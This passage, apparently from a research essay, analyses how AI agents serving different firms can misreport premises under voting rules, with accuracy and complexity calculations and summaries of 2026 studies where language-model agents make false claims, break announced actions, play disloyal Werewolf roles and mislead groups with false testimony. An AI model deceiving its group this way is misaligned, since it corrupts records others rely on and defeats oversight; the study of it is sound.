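Großmann concedes that none of the studies he cites established that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. The supplier case assumes its agents are loyal, so it doesn't provide that evidence either. But it shows that a group can fail without conformity, confusion or divided labour, because each agent can understand the whole problem and do exactly what its firm wants.

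### How often the group decides correctly

Two of the three agents sincerely opposed the contract, and their misreports produced the decision that a direct vote would have given. The false record may still matter, because if the firms had wanted that result, they could have held a direct vote without recording anything false about the supplier. In larger groups, a direct vote can also be much less accurate than sincere premise-based voting.

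Rabinowicz and Bovens compare the two procedures for sincere voters, using Condorcet's 1785 theorem. If voters are independent and each is more likely than not to be right about a yes-or-no question, a majority is more likely to be right than any one of them, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. Rabinowicz and Bovens leave open how much premise-based voting would suffer from strategic votes. Combining their formulas with Dietrich and List's equivalence theorem gives an answer for outcome-oriented agents.

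Suppose that each premise is true with probability 1/2, independently of the other, and that each agent judges each premise correctly with probability 0.7, independently of everything else. Let M be the probability that a sincere majority is right about one premise. With three agents, either all three are right or exactly two are, so

M = 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784.

If both premises are true, premise-based voting reaches the right decision only if the group judges both correctly, which has probability M². If only one is true, the group reaches the wrong decision only by accepting both, with probability M(1 − M). If neither is true, it reaches the wrong decision only by misjudging both, with probability (1 − M)². Weighting these cases by 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 gives an overall accuracy of (1 + M²)/2, or 0.807 for three agents.

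Outcome-oriented agents vote yes on both premises if they accept both, and no on both otherwise. An agent accepts both with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 if both are true, 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 if only one is true, and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 if neither is. The firms sign if a majority of agents accepts both. The table gives the probability of the right decision.

| Facts about the supplier | 3 agents, sincere | 3 agents, outcome-oriented | 11 agents, sincere | 11 agents, outcome-oriented |
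|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both premises true | 0.615 | 0.485 | 0.850 | 0.473 |
| One premise true | 0.831 | 0.886 | 0.928 | 0.985 |
| Neither premise true | 0.953 | 0.977 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| Overall | 0.807 | 0.809 | 0.925 | 0.861 |

With three agents, misreporting makes the group more cautious but barely changes its overall accuracy. In a thousand such decisions, sincere agents would sign about 96 bad contracts and refuse about 96 good ones. Outcome-oriented agents would sign about 63 bad ones and refuse about 129 good ones. A firm that worries more about signing a bad contract than missing a good one might prefer the outcome-oriented agents.

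As a group grows, its majority becomes more likely to vote the way each member usually votes. When agents report sincerely, the group takes a separate majority on each premise, so an agent that is wrong about delivery can still help the group get security right. The group's accuracy then approaches 1 as it grows. An outcome-oriented agent votes for a good supplier only if it is right about both premises, which happens 49% of the time. Because this is less than half, adding agents makes the group more likely to reject a good supplier. Overall accuracy falls to 0.855 with 101 agents and 0.816 with 1,001, and approaches 0.75, the accuracy of a group that always refuses.

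That limit holds only if the agents are right less than about 70.7% of the time, since 0.707² is roughly 1/2. Above this threshold, most agents recognise a good supplier, and large groups approach perfect accuracy whether the agents are sincere or outcome-oriented. Misreporting still makes smaller groups less accurate. With eleven agents that are each right 75% of the time, accuracy is 0.966 if they are sincere and 0.912 if they are outcome-oriented.

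The limit of 0.75 also depends on each agent wanting its own judgment of the contract to prevail. De Clippel and Eliaz prove that voters with a common interest almost always approach the best possible decision in large groups, even if they vote only on the conclusion. Such agents could correct for being too cautious. If every agent that accepted only one premise voted to sign one time in ten, the chance that an agent votes yes would rise from 0.49 to 0.532 for a good supplier. The chance would be only 0.268 for a supplier that meets one condition and 0.132 for one that meets neither, so the majority in a large enough group would almost certainly be right in every case. An agent that wants its own judgment to prevail has no reason to vote this way.

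Misreporting can make the group's findings on the premises less accurate even when it doesn't make the decision worse. Outcome-oriented agents vote the same way on both premises, so the group always accepts both or rejects both. When only one premise is true, which is half the time, one of the group's findings must be false.

| Agents | Right decision, sincere | Right decision, outcome-oriented | Both findings right, sincere | Both findings right, outcome-oriented |
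|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.807 | 0.809 | 0.615 | 0.366 |
| 11 | 0.925 | 0.861 | 0.850 | 0.368 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 |

With three outcome-oriented agents, the group's finding on security is right 62% of the time, whereas any one of the agents, asked privately and answering honestly, would be right 70% of the time.

### Biases that cancel, and errors that don't

Principals may also want opposite things, and their agents' misreports could then cancel out. If firm 1 wants the contract and firm 2 opposes it, both regardless of the facts, their agents contribute one yes and one no on each premise, so sincere agent 3 decides both premises. This removes the bias but also loses the information that agents 1 and 2 had. The chance of a correct decision drops from 0.807 to (1 + 0.7²)/2 = 0.745, which is the accuracy of a single sincere agent. In a group of eleven with four biased agents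 on each side, the other three decide, and accuracy falls from 0.925 to 0.807.

For misreports to cancel out, roughly equal numbers of agents must also misreport in each direction. Suppose four of the eleven agents vote no on everything, one votes yes on everything and six are sincere. A true premise needs six yes votes, so at least five of the six sincere agents must judge it correctly, which happens only 42% of the time.

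All these figures are based on the assumption that agents make their mistakes independently, which is optimistic for AI agents that share a model or read the same files. In their 2026 paper, Dietrich and List allow for causes that mislead everyone at once and show that even a very large group then usually remains fallible. If a forged audit report misleads nearly all the agents in one case in twenty, adding more agents won't correct the finding in those cases.

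Agents can also lose their independence by watching one another. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) gives the example of a prediction market in which AI agents follow early signals and suppress minority views. It suggests waiting before publishing the group's overall position. The three firms could similarly collect all the reports before revealing any. That would protect the agents' independence but wouldn't stop an agent from misreporting.

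### When a later decision relies on the record

Firms may rely on the record of the contract vote in later decisions. Suppose firm 1 later considers buying software from the same supplier, and only security matters for this purchase. It sees that the group judged the supplier insecure and buys elsewhere. But agents 1 and 2 both believed the supplier was secure, which was enough for a majority. Agent 2 reported the opposite to stop the earlier contract.

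The accuracy model shows how little evidence such a finding provides. Before anyone votes, the supplier has a 50% chance of being secure. If a group of three sincere agents finds it insecure, that chance drops to 22%. If the three agents are outcome-oriented, it drops only to 43%, because such agents often vote no on security when their real doubt is about delivery. With eleven agents, the chance drops to 8% if they are sincere but still only to 43% if they are outcome-oriented. A reader who assumes the votes were sincere will therefore be far too confident that the supplier is insecure, and this overconfidence grows with the size of the group.

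Positive findings are more reliable in this model because an outcome-oriented agent reports that the supplier is secure only when it accepts both premises. When three such agents find the supplier secure, it is secure 81% of the time, compared with 78% for sincere agents. This advantage disappears if a principal wants the contract regardless of what its agent believes. A firm short of parts may have its agent vouch for a supplier the agent distrusts, and an insurer that relies on the finding will then cover a risk it would otherwise have refused.

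Firm 1 could ask the agents to assess security again. With no contract at stake, agent 2 might answer truthfully, and the finding would be reversed by two votes to one even though the supplier had not changed. The firms would then have to either keep a finding that most of their agents reject or explain why they had reversed it.

Agents can also change what they report if they expect the group's findings to be reused. Dietrich and List observe that caring about the premises makes sense when the findings set precedents for later decisions. If firm 3 expects to need the same supplier for urgent deliveries next year, a false finding of lateness could harm it more than the unwanted contract would, so its agent has a reason to tell the truth about *b*. If firm 2 owns part of a rival of the supplier, it benefits from a finding that the supplier is insecure both when the contract fails and whenever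 someone later consults the record.

Reuse also gives the supplier more reason to contest the finding, but contesting it may not help. If agent 2 voted no because its firm has a stake in the rival, a flawless new audit answers the recorded objection but does not change agent 2's real reason, so agent 2 can vote no again.

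## What an agent must know and compute to misreport

An agent may be unable to exploit an opportunity to misreport because it doesn't know how the others will vote or can't work out which false report would help it. Under premise-based voting, neither problem stops an outcome-oriented agent that opposes the contract. Voting no on both premises is, as before, its best report whatever the others do (a *weakly dominant* one), so it doesn't have to predict their votes or compare possible false reports. It only has to know the connection rule and which decision it wants. Having ten premises instead of two wouldn't make the choice harder, since it would vote no on all of them.

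An agent that doesn't know the other votes can end up adding more false answers to the collective record. Suppose a contract has to pass ten tests, and an agent that wants to block it believes the supplier fails only one. If the agent knew that one of the other nine tests was passing by a single vote, it could block the contract with one false answer. If it knows nothing about the votes, its safest course is to reject the supplier on all ten tests, which takes nine false answers.

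Denying every premise works because each premise can only count in favour of the contract. Suppose instead that the firms want a supplier that holds exactly one of two rival certificates. An opponent that denies both might change the finding from two certificates to one, and so secure the contract it wanted to stop. Under a connection rule like this, the best report depends on the other votes, and finding it can take substantial computation.

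### When a profitable lie is hard to find

*Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* studies how hard it is for an agent to tell whether any misreport would help it under premise-based voting. The agent wants as few disagreements with the group as possible, counted over the whole agenda. If the conclusion is a plain conjunction that appears once on the agenda, no misreport helps. To overturn the conclusion, the agent must get the group to reject at least one premise that the agent accepts, so it loses at least as much as it gains.

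With more complicated conclusions, the question is NP-complete, so a computer can check a proposed answer quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. The proof shows that an agent able to answer the question could also solve the satisfiability problem, which is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the formula true.

In a small example, suppose the firms will accept a supplier if an existing agreement covers it (*q*₁), or if it has a local office (*q*₂) and its equipment meets a compatibility condition φ. The condition φ is that the supplier uses exactly one of two encryption systems, *p*₁ and *p*₂. The agenda includes the conclusion in four different wordings, so the conclusion counts four times.

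| | *p*₁ | *p*₂ | *q*₁ | *q*₂ | Conclusion (counts four times) | Agent 3's disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | |
| Agent 2 | No | No | No | Yes | No | |
| Agent 3, sincere | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | |
| Group, all sincere | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | 5 |
| Agent 3, misreporting | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| Group, after the misreport | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | 3 |

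Agents 1 and 2 disagree about *p*₁, *p*₂ and *q*₂, so agent 3 has the deciding vote on all three. They both reject *q*₁, so agent 3 can't get it accepted. To get the conclusion accepted, agent 3 must accept *q*₂ and report a combination of encryption systems that satisfies φ. The combination is obvious with two systems, but with fifty technical options and complicated conditions on them, agent 3 gains if and only if it can solve the satisfiability problem for φ.

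Agent 3 would face the same search if it cared only about the conclusion. The difficulty comes from the connection rule, under which an option can help in one combination and hurt in another. This theorem gives no protection to firms that set ordinary criteria, where a supplier must simply meet each one.

Manipulation is harder still under the Kemeny rule, which minimises total disagreement with the agents' reports. *Complexity Results for Manipulation, Bribery and Control of the Kemeny Procedure* proves that even checking whether a given misreport works can require solving an NP-complete problem. Because the rule can produce ties, the paper considers five definitions of success. The strictest requires every result the misreport could produce to be better for the agent than every result its honest report could produce. The loosest requires only that some new result be better than some old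 one. Manipulation is equally hard under all five definitions, and the problem is just as hard for an outsider, such as the supplier, that wants to bribe several agents and dictate their reports.

The Kemeny rule makes computation hard for the group as well as the manipulator. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* shows that computing the rule's result is intractable in general, even when the reports are honest. Premise-based voting is easier for the group, which only has to count votes and apply the connection rule.

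The Kemeny rule also has a protection that doesn't depend on manipulation being difficult. Botan and Endriss (2020), in *Majority-Strategyproofness in Judgment Aggregation*, prove that the rule is immune to manipulation if propositionwise majorities are consistent in either the sincere profile or the profile the manipulator is trying to reach. This guarantee can't extend to an agent that cares only about the contract. In the earlier example of this rule, agent 3 blocked the contract by reporting that it rejected both premises, even though the majorities in the resulting profile were consistent.

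### The limits of worst-case hardness

These worst-case theorems imply that no known method is fast on every possible agenda, but some methods could still be fast on most agendas that firms would use. Both complexity papers warn that their results do not establish stronger protection against misreporting.

The hard cases need only three agents, so the difficulty grows with the number of connected questions, not with the size of the group. With three firms and two premises, an agent has four possible reports and can try them all. Ten independent premises allow 1,024 reports, and twenty allow about a million. An agent that can write and run a short program could check that many quickly if it knew the other votes. For longer agendas, it could use a general-purpose solver. *Egalitarian Judgment Aggregation* proves that manipulating the rule it proposes is very hard in general, and shows how to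 tackle the problem with answer set programming, in which the user states a search problem as logical rules and a solver looks for solutions.

Hardness could also hinder the firms' own checks. An auditor checking whether agent 3 could have gained by lying would have to solve the same problem as agent 3.

### What an agent knows about the others

An agent's ignorance of the others' judgments protects the group better when the agent has something to lose by lying. Suppose agent 3 cares most about blocking the contract, but would also like the record to show its true view of delivery. It rejects *a*, accepts *b* and is considering a false vote against *b*. The other two agents can hold sixteen combinations of judgments.

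| What agent 3 knows | Lie blocks the contract | Lie only spoils the delivery finding | Lie has no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Both others accept *a* | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| At least one other rejects *a* | 0 | 6 | 6 |

If agent 3 knows nothing about the others' votes, the lie may be pointless, because the contract may fail on security anyway. In *Strategic manipulation in judgment aggregation under higher-level reasoning*, Terzopoulou and Endriss (2021) study agents with partial information that avoid a lie if it might leave them worse off. If agent 3 were this cautious, it would vote honestly. But once it learns that both of the others accept *a*, the lie can no longer leave it worse off, even if it does not know how they will vote on *b*.

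With more premises, a cautious agent of this kind stays honest as long as it doesn't know the others' judgments on at least two of them. Whichever premise it considers lying about, at least one of the unknown premises is a different one, and the others might all reject it, in which case the contract would fail without the lie. With three agents and ten premises, an agent that is missing the others' judgments on only two premises has narrowed 1,048,576 possible combinations down to 16 and still has a reason to tell the truth.

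Such extreme caution is a strong assumption. Suppose instead that agent 3 treats the sixteen combinations as equally likely, and values blocking the contract *w* times as much as a correct finding on delivery. By lying, it gains *w* − 1 in two combinations and loses 1 in six others, so lying benefits it on average when 2(*w* − 1) > 6, or *w* > 4. A firm that stands to lose a lot from the contract could easily value blocking it more than four times as much as a correct finding.

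An agent can get the missing information from discussion before the vote or from the order of voting. If the group announces the result on *a* before it votes on *b*, agent 3 can deny *b* when *a* has passed and tell the truth when *a* has failed. Collecting sealed votes on both premises at once prevents this. The agents could still share audit reports and shipping records beforehand without saying how they will vote, but an AI agent might then guess the others' votes by asking a fresh copy of the same model to judge the same files.

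Terzopoulou and Endriss note that the impossibility theorem described earlier, under which only dictatorship met all of Dietrich and List's conditions, fails for agents with partial information. They add that the *plurality rule*, which adopts the judgment set that the most agents submit, played an important part in showing this. Suppose seven agents use the rule, and one of them accepts only premise *a*. To stop the group from accepting both premises, it might report that it accepts neither, if it thought that set had a better chance of winning than its own. But suppose three agents, including this one, accept only *a*, three accept both premises and one accepts neither. If ties go to the agent's own set, that set wins when it votes honestly, but the set with both premises wins if it switches. A cautious agent with no information about the others can't rule this case out, so it votes honestly.

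That protection disappears when a principal wants the opposite of what its agent believes. An agent that accepts both premises but whose firm opposes the contract can safely report accepting neither, because taking a vote away from the set that accepts both can never help that set win.

### Agents that anticipate one another's lies

Agents may also expect the others to lie. Suppose agents 2 and 3 care only about the contract, know everyone's sincere judgments and lie only when a lie would change the result. If each expects the other to be honest, each lies by rejecting both premises. If each expects the other to lie, each thinks that lie will be enough to block the contract and tells the truth, so the firms sign. If each then expects the other to reason this way and be honest, both lie again.

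Terzopoulou and Endriss prove that this kind of reasoning gives no lasting protection to a rule that agents can manipulate when they expect honesty. For any depth of reasoning, there is a greater depth at which agents can manipulate the rule. A rule that is safe from agents that expect honesty remains safe however many further steps they take. Agents 2 and 3 can also avoid the guessing by rejecting both premises every time.

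### Trading false votes

Agents that can't gain by lying alone may gain by lying together. *Group Manipulation in Judgment Aggregation* (Botan, Novaro and Endriss, 2016) gives an example with five agents and three propositions, which could be whether a supplier meets three unrelated standards. The agents decide each proposition by majority vote, and every agent wants the group's decisions to match its own judgments on as many propositions as possible.

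| | Security | Delivery | Emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Agent 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Agents 4 and 5 | No | No | No |
| Sincere majority | No | No | No |
| Majority if agents 1–3 accept everything | Yes | Yes | Yes |

When everyone is sincere, agents 1, 2 and 3 each disagree with the group on two standards. If each of them falsely accepts the one standard it thinks the supplier fails, the supplier passes all three by three votes to two, and each of these agents disagrees with the group on only one. The record then contains three findings that most of the agents believe are false, although no agent can manipulate majority voting alone.

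Two agents can't both gain by trading false votes under a rule that is independent and monotonic and that treats all propositions alike and yes and no alike. Honest votes already serve both agents best on propositions where they agree, and where they differ, a false vote by one helps the other at its own expense. To gain overall, each agent would need the other to make more of these sacrifices than it made itself, which can't be true of both.

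When three agents cooperate, one agent's sacrifice can benefit the other two. Botan and colleagues prove that when more than three agents vote on logically unconnected propositions, three of them can sometimes gain this way under any rule that uses the same threshold for every proposition, unless the rule always accepts or always rejects everything. They leave open how far logical connections between the propositions would limit such trades. In a group of exactly three, majority voting prevents these trades, but a unanimity rule doesn't. If each of the three firms' agents rejects a different standard, a unanimity rule rejects all three standards, and all the agents gain if they all vote to accept all three.

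But the deal is fragile, because agent 1 can go back to rejecting security once agents 2 and 3 have kept their side. The security standard then fails, the other two pass, and the group agrees with agent 1 on everything. Agent 1 has the same incentive to break the deal whatever agents 2 and 3 do.

| Partners that keep the deal | Agent's disagreements if it keeps the deal | Agent's disagreements if it votes honestly |
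|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 0 |
| One | 2 | 1 |
| Neither | 3 | 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which defecting means telling the truth. Botan and colleagues prove that if coalition members can defect, the even-handed rules that coalitions of any size cannot manipulate are again exactly the independent and monotonic ones.

Whether members will back out of a deal depends partly on whether they can see each other's votes afterwards. If the firms publish each agent's votes, partners can identify a defector and refuse to deal with it at the next contract. Keeping the votes secret makes deals harder to enforce, but it also makes it harder for an auditor to trace a false finding to the agent that caused it. Opponents of a contract under premise-based voting don't need enforcement, because an outcome-oriented agent that has promised to reject both premises gains nothing by breaking its word.

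### A benchmark for language-model voters

*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, June 2026) tests how well language models find profitable misreports in 600 small elections. In each election, a model receives its own true ranking of three to five candidates, the ballots of the other four voters, the voting rule and the method for breaking ties, and then submits a ballot. The elections use five rules, including plurality, instant-runoff voting and the Borda count, which awards points by rank.

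The elections are small enough for a program to try every ballot the model could cast, at most 120, and record which ones would give the model a better winner. In exactly half of the elections, at least one ballot would. The scoring can therefore distinguish among a model that finds a useful lie, one that miscalculates, and one that lies when no lie can help. Four versions of the prompt ask the model to vote sincerely, get the best winner it can, remember the importance of honest voting, or act as an expert in voting theory.

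The paper contains no results for language models, but it gives baselines for comparison. A voter that picks a valid ballot at random makes a profitable misreport in 22% of the elections where one exists. The rate ranges from 13% under the Borda count to 30% under instant-runoff voting, but it doesn't predict which rules would be easiest for a model to exploit. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues cite work by Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit, who trained more than 100,000 small neural networks to manipulate elections with limited information. For those networks, the Borda count was comparatively easy to manipulate and instant-runoff voting comparatively hard.

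The benchmark covers rankings of candidates, so a model that takes the test never has to say anything false about a supplier. The same method would work for premise-based voting, where the search is much smaller. With 64 profiles, three agents and four possible reports each, a program would need to check only 768 cases. A successful lie is also easier to find by chance. In the original supplier case, two of agent 3's four possible reports block the contract, so agent 3 would succeed half the time by picking a report at random.

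## What experiments with language models show

No published experiment appears to have tested the theory directly. Such a test would put language models in the position of the three firms' agents. Each model would read the same file on the supplier and, before being assigned a principal, judge whether the security was adequate and the deliveries punctual. It would then be told what its firm wanted and submit its reports, which a fixed rule would turn into a decision. Running the test under both premise-based and conclusion-based voting, with the same file and firms, would show whether the rule affects honesty.

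The test would also have to separate a model's ability to misreport strategically from its inclination to do so. A model has the ability if it can work out which false report would serve its principal, and the inclination if it submits such a report without being told to lie. A model that votes honestly may lack either one. Researchers could measure ability by asking the model for the report that best serves the firm, and inclination by telling it only what the firm wants and seeing whether it misreports.

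Existing studies contain parts of this design. In one task from *M3-BENCH* (2026), a set of games for language-model agents, a seven-member committee chooses between two policies. Each member has private preferences and gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time, so its evidence and its interests can favour different policies. But the committee decides a single question, so there are no premises to misstate. The election benchmark by Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues uses formal voting rules but has no facts for the voters to judge. PrincipalBench, by Li and Shi, includes principals but doesn't involve voting.

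### False reasons on behalf of a user

The closest study to a direct test is *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, November 2026), which simulates a company where four employees have personal AI agents divide up their work. Two data scientists, Alice and Carol, must each take one of two tasks. One task requires working with Bob, whom both want to avoid because he has harassed them. Their private messages show this, and also that both are better prepared for the task with Bob. The agents can read these messages but are instructed not to reveal or hint at anything private. Another employee's agent chairs the discussion and presses any agent that turns down a task to name the actual obstacle.

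Who should do a task depends partly on who is better prepared for it, so an agent that lies about this is misreporting a premise, much as agent 3 does when it denies that the supplier is punctual. Seven open-weight models, all recent when the study appeared, each played Alice's and Carol's agents in ten runs. Of the resulting 140 agents, 135 tried to avoid Bob.

| What the 135 agents did | Agents |
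|---|---|
| Made a false claim, for example that Alice was well prepared for the other task | 41 |
| Gave a true consideration as if it were the real reason | 66 |
| Neither | 28 |

Nobody told the agents to deceive, so the result is evidence that they were inclined to. For 20 of the 41 false claims, the agent acknowledged in its written reasoning that the claim was false before making it. In 18 of those, it then argued its doubt away. In the other 21 cases, the agent had earlier read a message contradicting the claim but never mentioned the conflict, so it is hard to tell whether it was misreporting or had reasoned itself into an error.

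The duty of confidentiality gave these agents an extra motive to lie, but it explains only part of the result. When the instructions didn't mention confidentiality, 71% of agents revealed the wish to avoid Bob, but 21% made false claims and 38% gave a substitute reason. Under the strictest instructions, only 1% revealed that wish, while false claims rose to 28% and substitute reasons to 41%. A firm that orders its agent to keep its stake in a rival supplier secret might therefore also get more false findings about the supplier.

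Taraz and colleagues also tried adding an instruction never to lie on Alice's behalf. About as many agents made false claims with the instruction (30 out of 100) as without it (28). The number that made false claims without acknowledging the falsehood in their reasoning rose from 9 to 16 with the instruction. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the instruction made agents less likely to examine their claims and no more likely to tell the truth.

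A second experiment is like the check suggested earlier for agent 3, in which a copy of the agent gets the same file but a principal with different wishes. A colleague asks Alice for a meeting at the only time Bob is free. When Alice had no wish to avoid Bob, her agent usually proposed moving the colleague's meeting. When she wanted to avoid him, GPT-5.6 Sol presented the meeting as fixed in 8 of 10 runs, although 11 of 20 GPT-5.6 Sol agents had made no deceptive statement in the main experiment. By contrast, all the Kimi K3 agents deceived in the main experiment, but few presented the meeting as fixed in the second. The second experiment had stricter confidentiality instructions, which may account for some of the difference. Still, a firm that had seen a model behave honestly in one of these settings would have learned little about how it behaves in the other.

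These agents put their users' names on a shared task board, and no voting rule counted what they said. Of the 70 runs, 54 ended without a valid division of the work, so a false claim often achieved nothing. All the results come from one scenario, in which the motive for lying was unusually sympathetic. A model that lies to keep Alice away from a man who harassed her might not lie to protect a firm's shares in a rival supplier.

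### Whether models respond to the rule

The theory predicts that agents misreport less under rules that don't reward it. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tested a version of this prediction. Five agents, cast as job seekers, students or parents, each had a true ranking of five companies, high schools or nurseries. Each agent submitted a ranking, and a fixed procedure used the submitted rankings to assign places. The agents knew everyone's preferences, which made strategic misreporting easier. The models were GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025.

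Two of the procedures were deferred acceptance, which many school systems use, and random serial dictatorship, in which agents take turns, in random order, choosing from the remaining places. Both are strategy-proof for the agents that submitted rankings, meaning that none could gain by misreporting, and nearly all of those rankings were truthful. Many rankings were false under the Boston mechanism, which fills places with applicants who ranked them first before considering second choices, so an applicant can lose out by ranking a very popular place first. The models therefore had some ability to recognise when a false ranking might help, and some inclination to submit one.

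The exception was top trading cycles, a procedure in which agents in effect swap places with one another. It is also strategy-proof, but Gemini's rates of truthful reporting were mostly between 70% and 90%, lower than under a variant of deferred acceptance that agents can manipulate. Since no false ranking can help an agent under top trading cycles, these misreports look like failures of understanding. A model that misunderstands a strategy-proof rule may misreport even though it gains nothing by doing so, and the three firms would get a false record whether the misreport was strategic or mistaken.

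Models may submit a false ranking, which misstates what someone wants, more readily than they would misstate a fact about deliveries, as agent 3 would have to do. Hoshino and colleagues also ran GPT-5.2 with its reasoning turned off, so the study probably understates how well the model could have found profitable misreports.

### A reader can correct a known bias, but a vote count can't

*Truthful AI Advisors*, from June 2026, asks models to report facts. A model is given a number ω between 0 and 1 and sends a message to a receiver, who then chooses an action *a*. The receiver's payoff is −(*a* − ω)², which is highest when the action equals the number. The model's payoff is −(*a* − ω − *b*)², which is highest when the action is above the number by a fixed bias *b*. The message doesn't itself affect the model's payoff, and the receiver can't check it.

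Crawford and Sobel worked out the theory of such messages in 1982. A biased adviser can't credibly report an exact number, because a receiver who believed it would give the adviser a reason to exaggerate. In the most informative equilibrium, the adviser reveals only which of several intervals contains the number. The number of intervals falls from seven with a bias of 0.01 to two, divided at 0.26, with a bias of 0.12.

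The study began with four models from 2024 and 2025 (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B). Each received 200 numbers at each of five bias levels under three wordings of the prompt, or 12,000 calls across the four models. The researchers then added four reasoning models from 2026 (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K3) and two more wordings, bringing the total to 39,569 calls.

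In the three original wordings, the models reported the number plus their bias rather than an interval. With no bias they reported the number exactly, and with a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of ω + *b*. On a scale from 0 (no information) to 1 (full disclosure), messages from biased models scored between 0.82 and 0.96, depending on the bias, compared with equilibrium values between 0.18 and 0.53. These averages exclude Llama, which broke the required format too often. It made almost no difference whether the prompt told a model to maximise its payoff or stressed honesty.

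The two extra prompt wordings help show whether the models can't send the strategic message or just don't. When the prompt included the number of intervals in the equilibrium, the reasoning models named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the bias, while the older models almost never did. The reasoning models could therefore produce the strategic message, at least with help, but didn't do so on their own.

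This is weaker evidence of honesty than it seems, because a strategic message wouldn't have benefited the adviser. The receiver was a statistical procedure fitted to each model's own messages, so it estimated the offset and subtracted it. With such a receiver, a vague message leaves the adviser worse off than an exact one. The study notes that it can't show what the models would do when vagueness benefits the adviser.

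A voting rule doesn't make this correction. In the earlier example with estimates of 10, 12 and 20 days, suppose the agent with the middle estimate adds 3 days to benefit its firm. A reader who knows it does this can subtract the 3 days, but the median rises from 12 to 15. The firms could write the subtraction into the rule, but an agent that knew this could add 6 days instead of 3.

With yes-or-no votes, even a reader who knows the size of an agent's bias can't undo it. Suppose an agent accepts *b* if it puts the chance of punctual delivery above 50%, and its loyalty adds 12 percentage points to its estimate. If it sincerely thinks the chance is 45%, its estimate becomes 57% and it votes yes. The reader could work back to 45% from a reported 57%, but can't tell from a yes vote whether the agent sincerely puts the chance at 45% or 80%. A mild exaggeration that would do no harm in a memo can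 therefore change the agent's judgment of a premise from false to true.

### Broken promises and changed objectives

Two other studies from 2026 used games in which players can gain by being dishonest. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, in six classic games for three to five players. In one, players put tokens into a common pot that grows and is then shared equally, so each player gains by keeping its own tokens while the others contribute. Every player first announces what it will do and then chooses in private.

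The models' actions differed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. In the games with only two options, they deviated more than 70% of the time when doing so was individually profitable. Shi and colleagues found that models with similar overall deviation rates differed considerably in how often their deviations hurt the group. They then used a judge model to examine the reasoning behind 20,428 deviations. For most of the nine models, the reasoning usually contained no sign that the model recognised it was breaking a promise.

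However, the researchers wrote the announcements, so the models were breaking promises they had never made. Shi and colleagues argue that a model that breaks an assigned promise would probably break its own too. But a model could just as well treat its own words as more binding than words attributed to it. Departing from an announced action is also different from stating a falsehood. The study does show that an earlier statement had little effect on what these models did when the prompt gave them payoffs and no other reason to keep to it.

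In *Even More Deception*, Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues (2026) changed one agent's objective but not its role in the group. Agent 2 is in a similar position, since it sits on the supplier committee like the others but serves a firm with a stake in a rival. The agents played Werewolf, a party game in which six villagers try to identify two hidden werewolves through discussion and majority votes. One villager, the Seer, can secretly learn other players' roles, and another, the Doctor, can protect a player each night. The researchers tested Qwen 3.5 27B, Gemma 4 31B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5 mini, running 30 games for each combination of model, role and objective.

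With the normal objectives, the village won about 71% of games. When one member of the village team had its own survival as its only goal, the win rate fell by almost 14 percentage points on average, though few of the individual drops were statistically significant. The damage was clearer when one member had the secret goal of helping the werewolves win. A disloyal Seer, which knew the most and so could mislead the others most, lowered the win rate by up to 57 points.

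Agents with different objectives reasoned very differently in private but made nearly the same public statements. If the same holds for joint decisions between firms, reading an agent's public explanations wouldn't reveal what its principal wants. However, Werewolf favours deception because its rules require some players to lie, and the researchers gave the disloyal agents their objectives. The results are therefore evidence of models' ability to deceive and of the harm one agent can do, but they provide little evidence of how often a model would deceive a committee that expected honesty.

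### What one false report does to a group

The definition of manipulability keeps the other agents' reports fixed, but in a real meeting, a false statement can also change what honest agents believe and how they vote. In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues measured this effect in August 2026 with groups of five agents and 120 short stories about an object that people move from place to place.

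In one story, a turnip goes from a green pantry to a blue box, then to a green bottle, and back to the pantry. No agent sees every move, but together they have enough information to work out where it ends up. Two agents see the last move, and in the honest condition both report it truthfully. In the deceptive condition, one of them is told to mislead the group, for example by claiming that the turnip later went back to the bottle. The agents share their testimony, discuss it for three rounds and vote privately after each round.

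Yan and colleagues ran all 120 stories in both conditions with three models from 2026, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.5. All five agents in a group used the same model. The researchers excluded the deceiver's vote, and the same agent's vote in the honest condition, and defined a majority as three of the remaining four votes.

| | Honest | One deceiver |
|---|---|---|
| Majority for the true location | 72.5% of runs | 14.2% of runs |
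| Rise in the share of votes for the false location, GPT-5.5 | | 44.0 points |
| The same, DeepSeek V4 Pro | | 44.4 points |
| The same, Grok 4.5 | | 37.9 points |

About half of the failures in the deceptive condition ended in a majority for the false location, and the rest ended without consensus. Most of the gap between the two conditions appeared after the agents read the testimony but before they discussed it. Discussion then helped honest groups find the truth and made deceived groups more likely to settle on the false location. The other agents adopted the false testimony far more often than the remaining honest witness's testimony (70.7% versus 25.4%).

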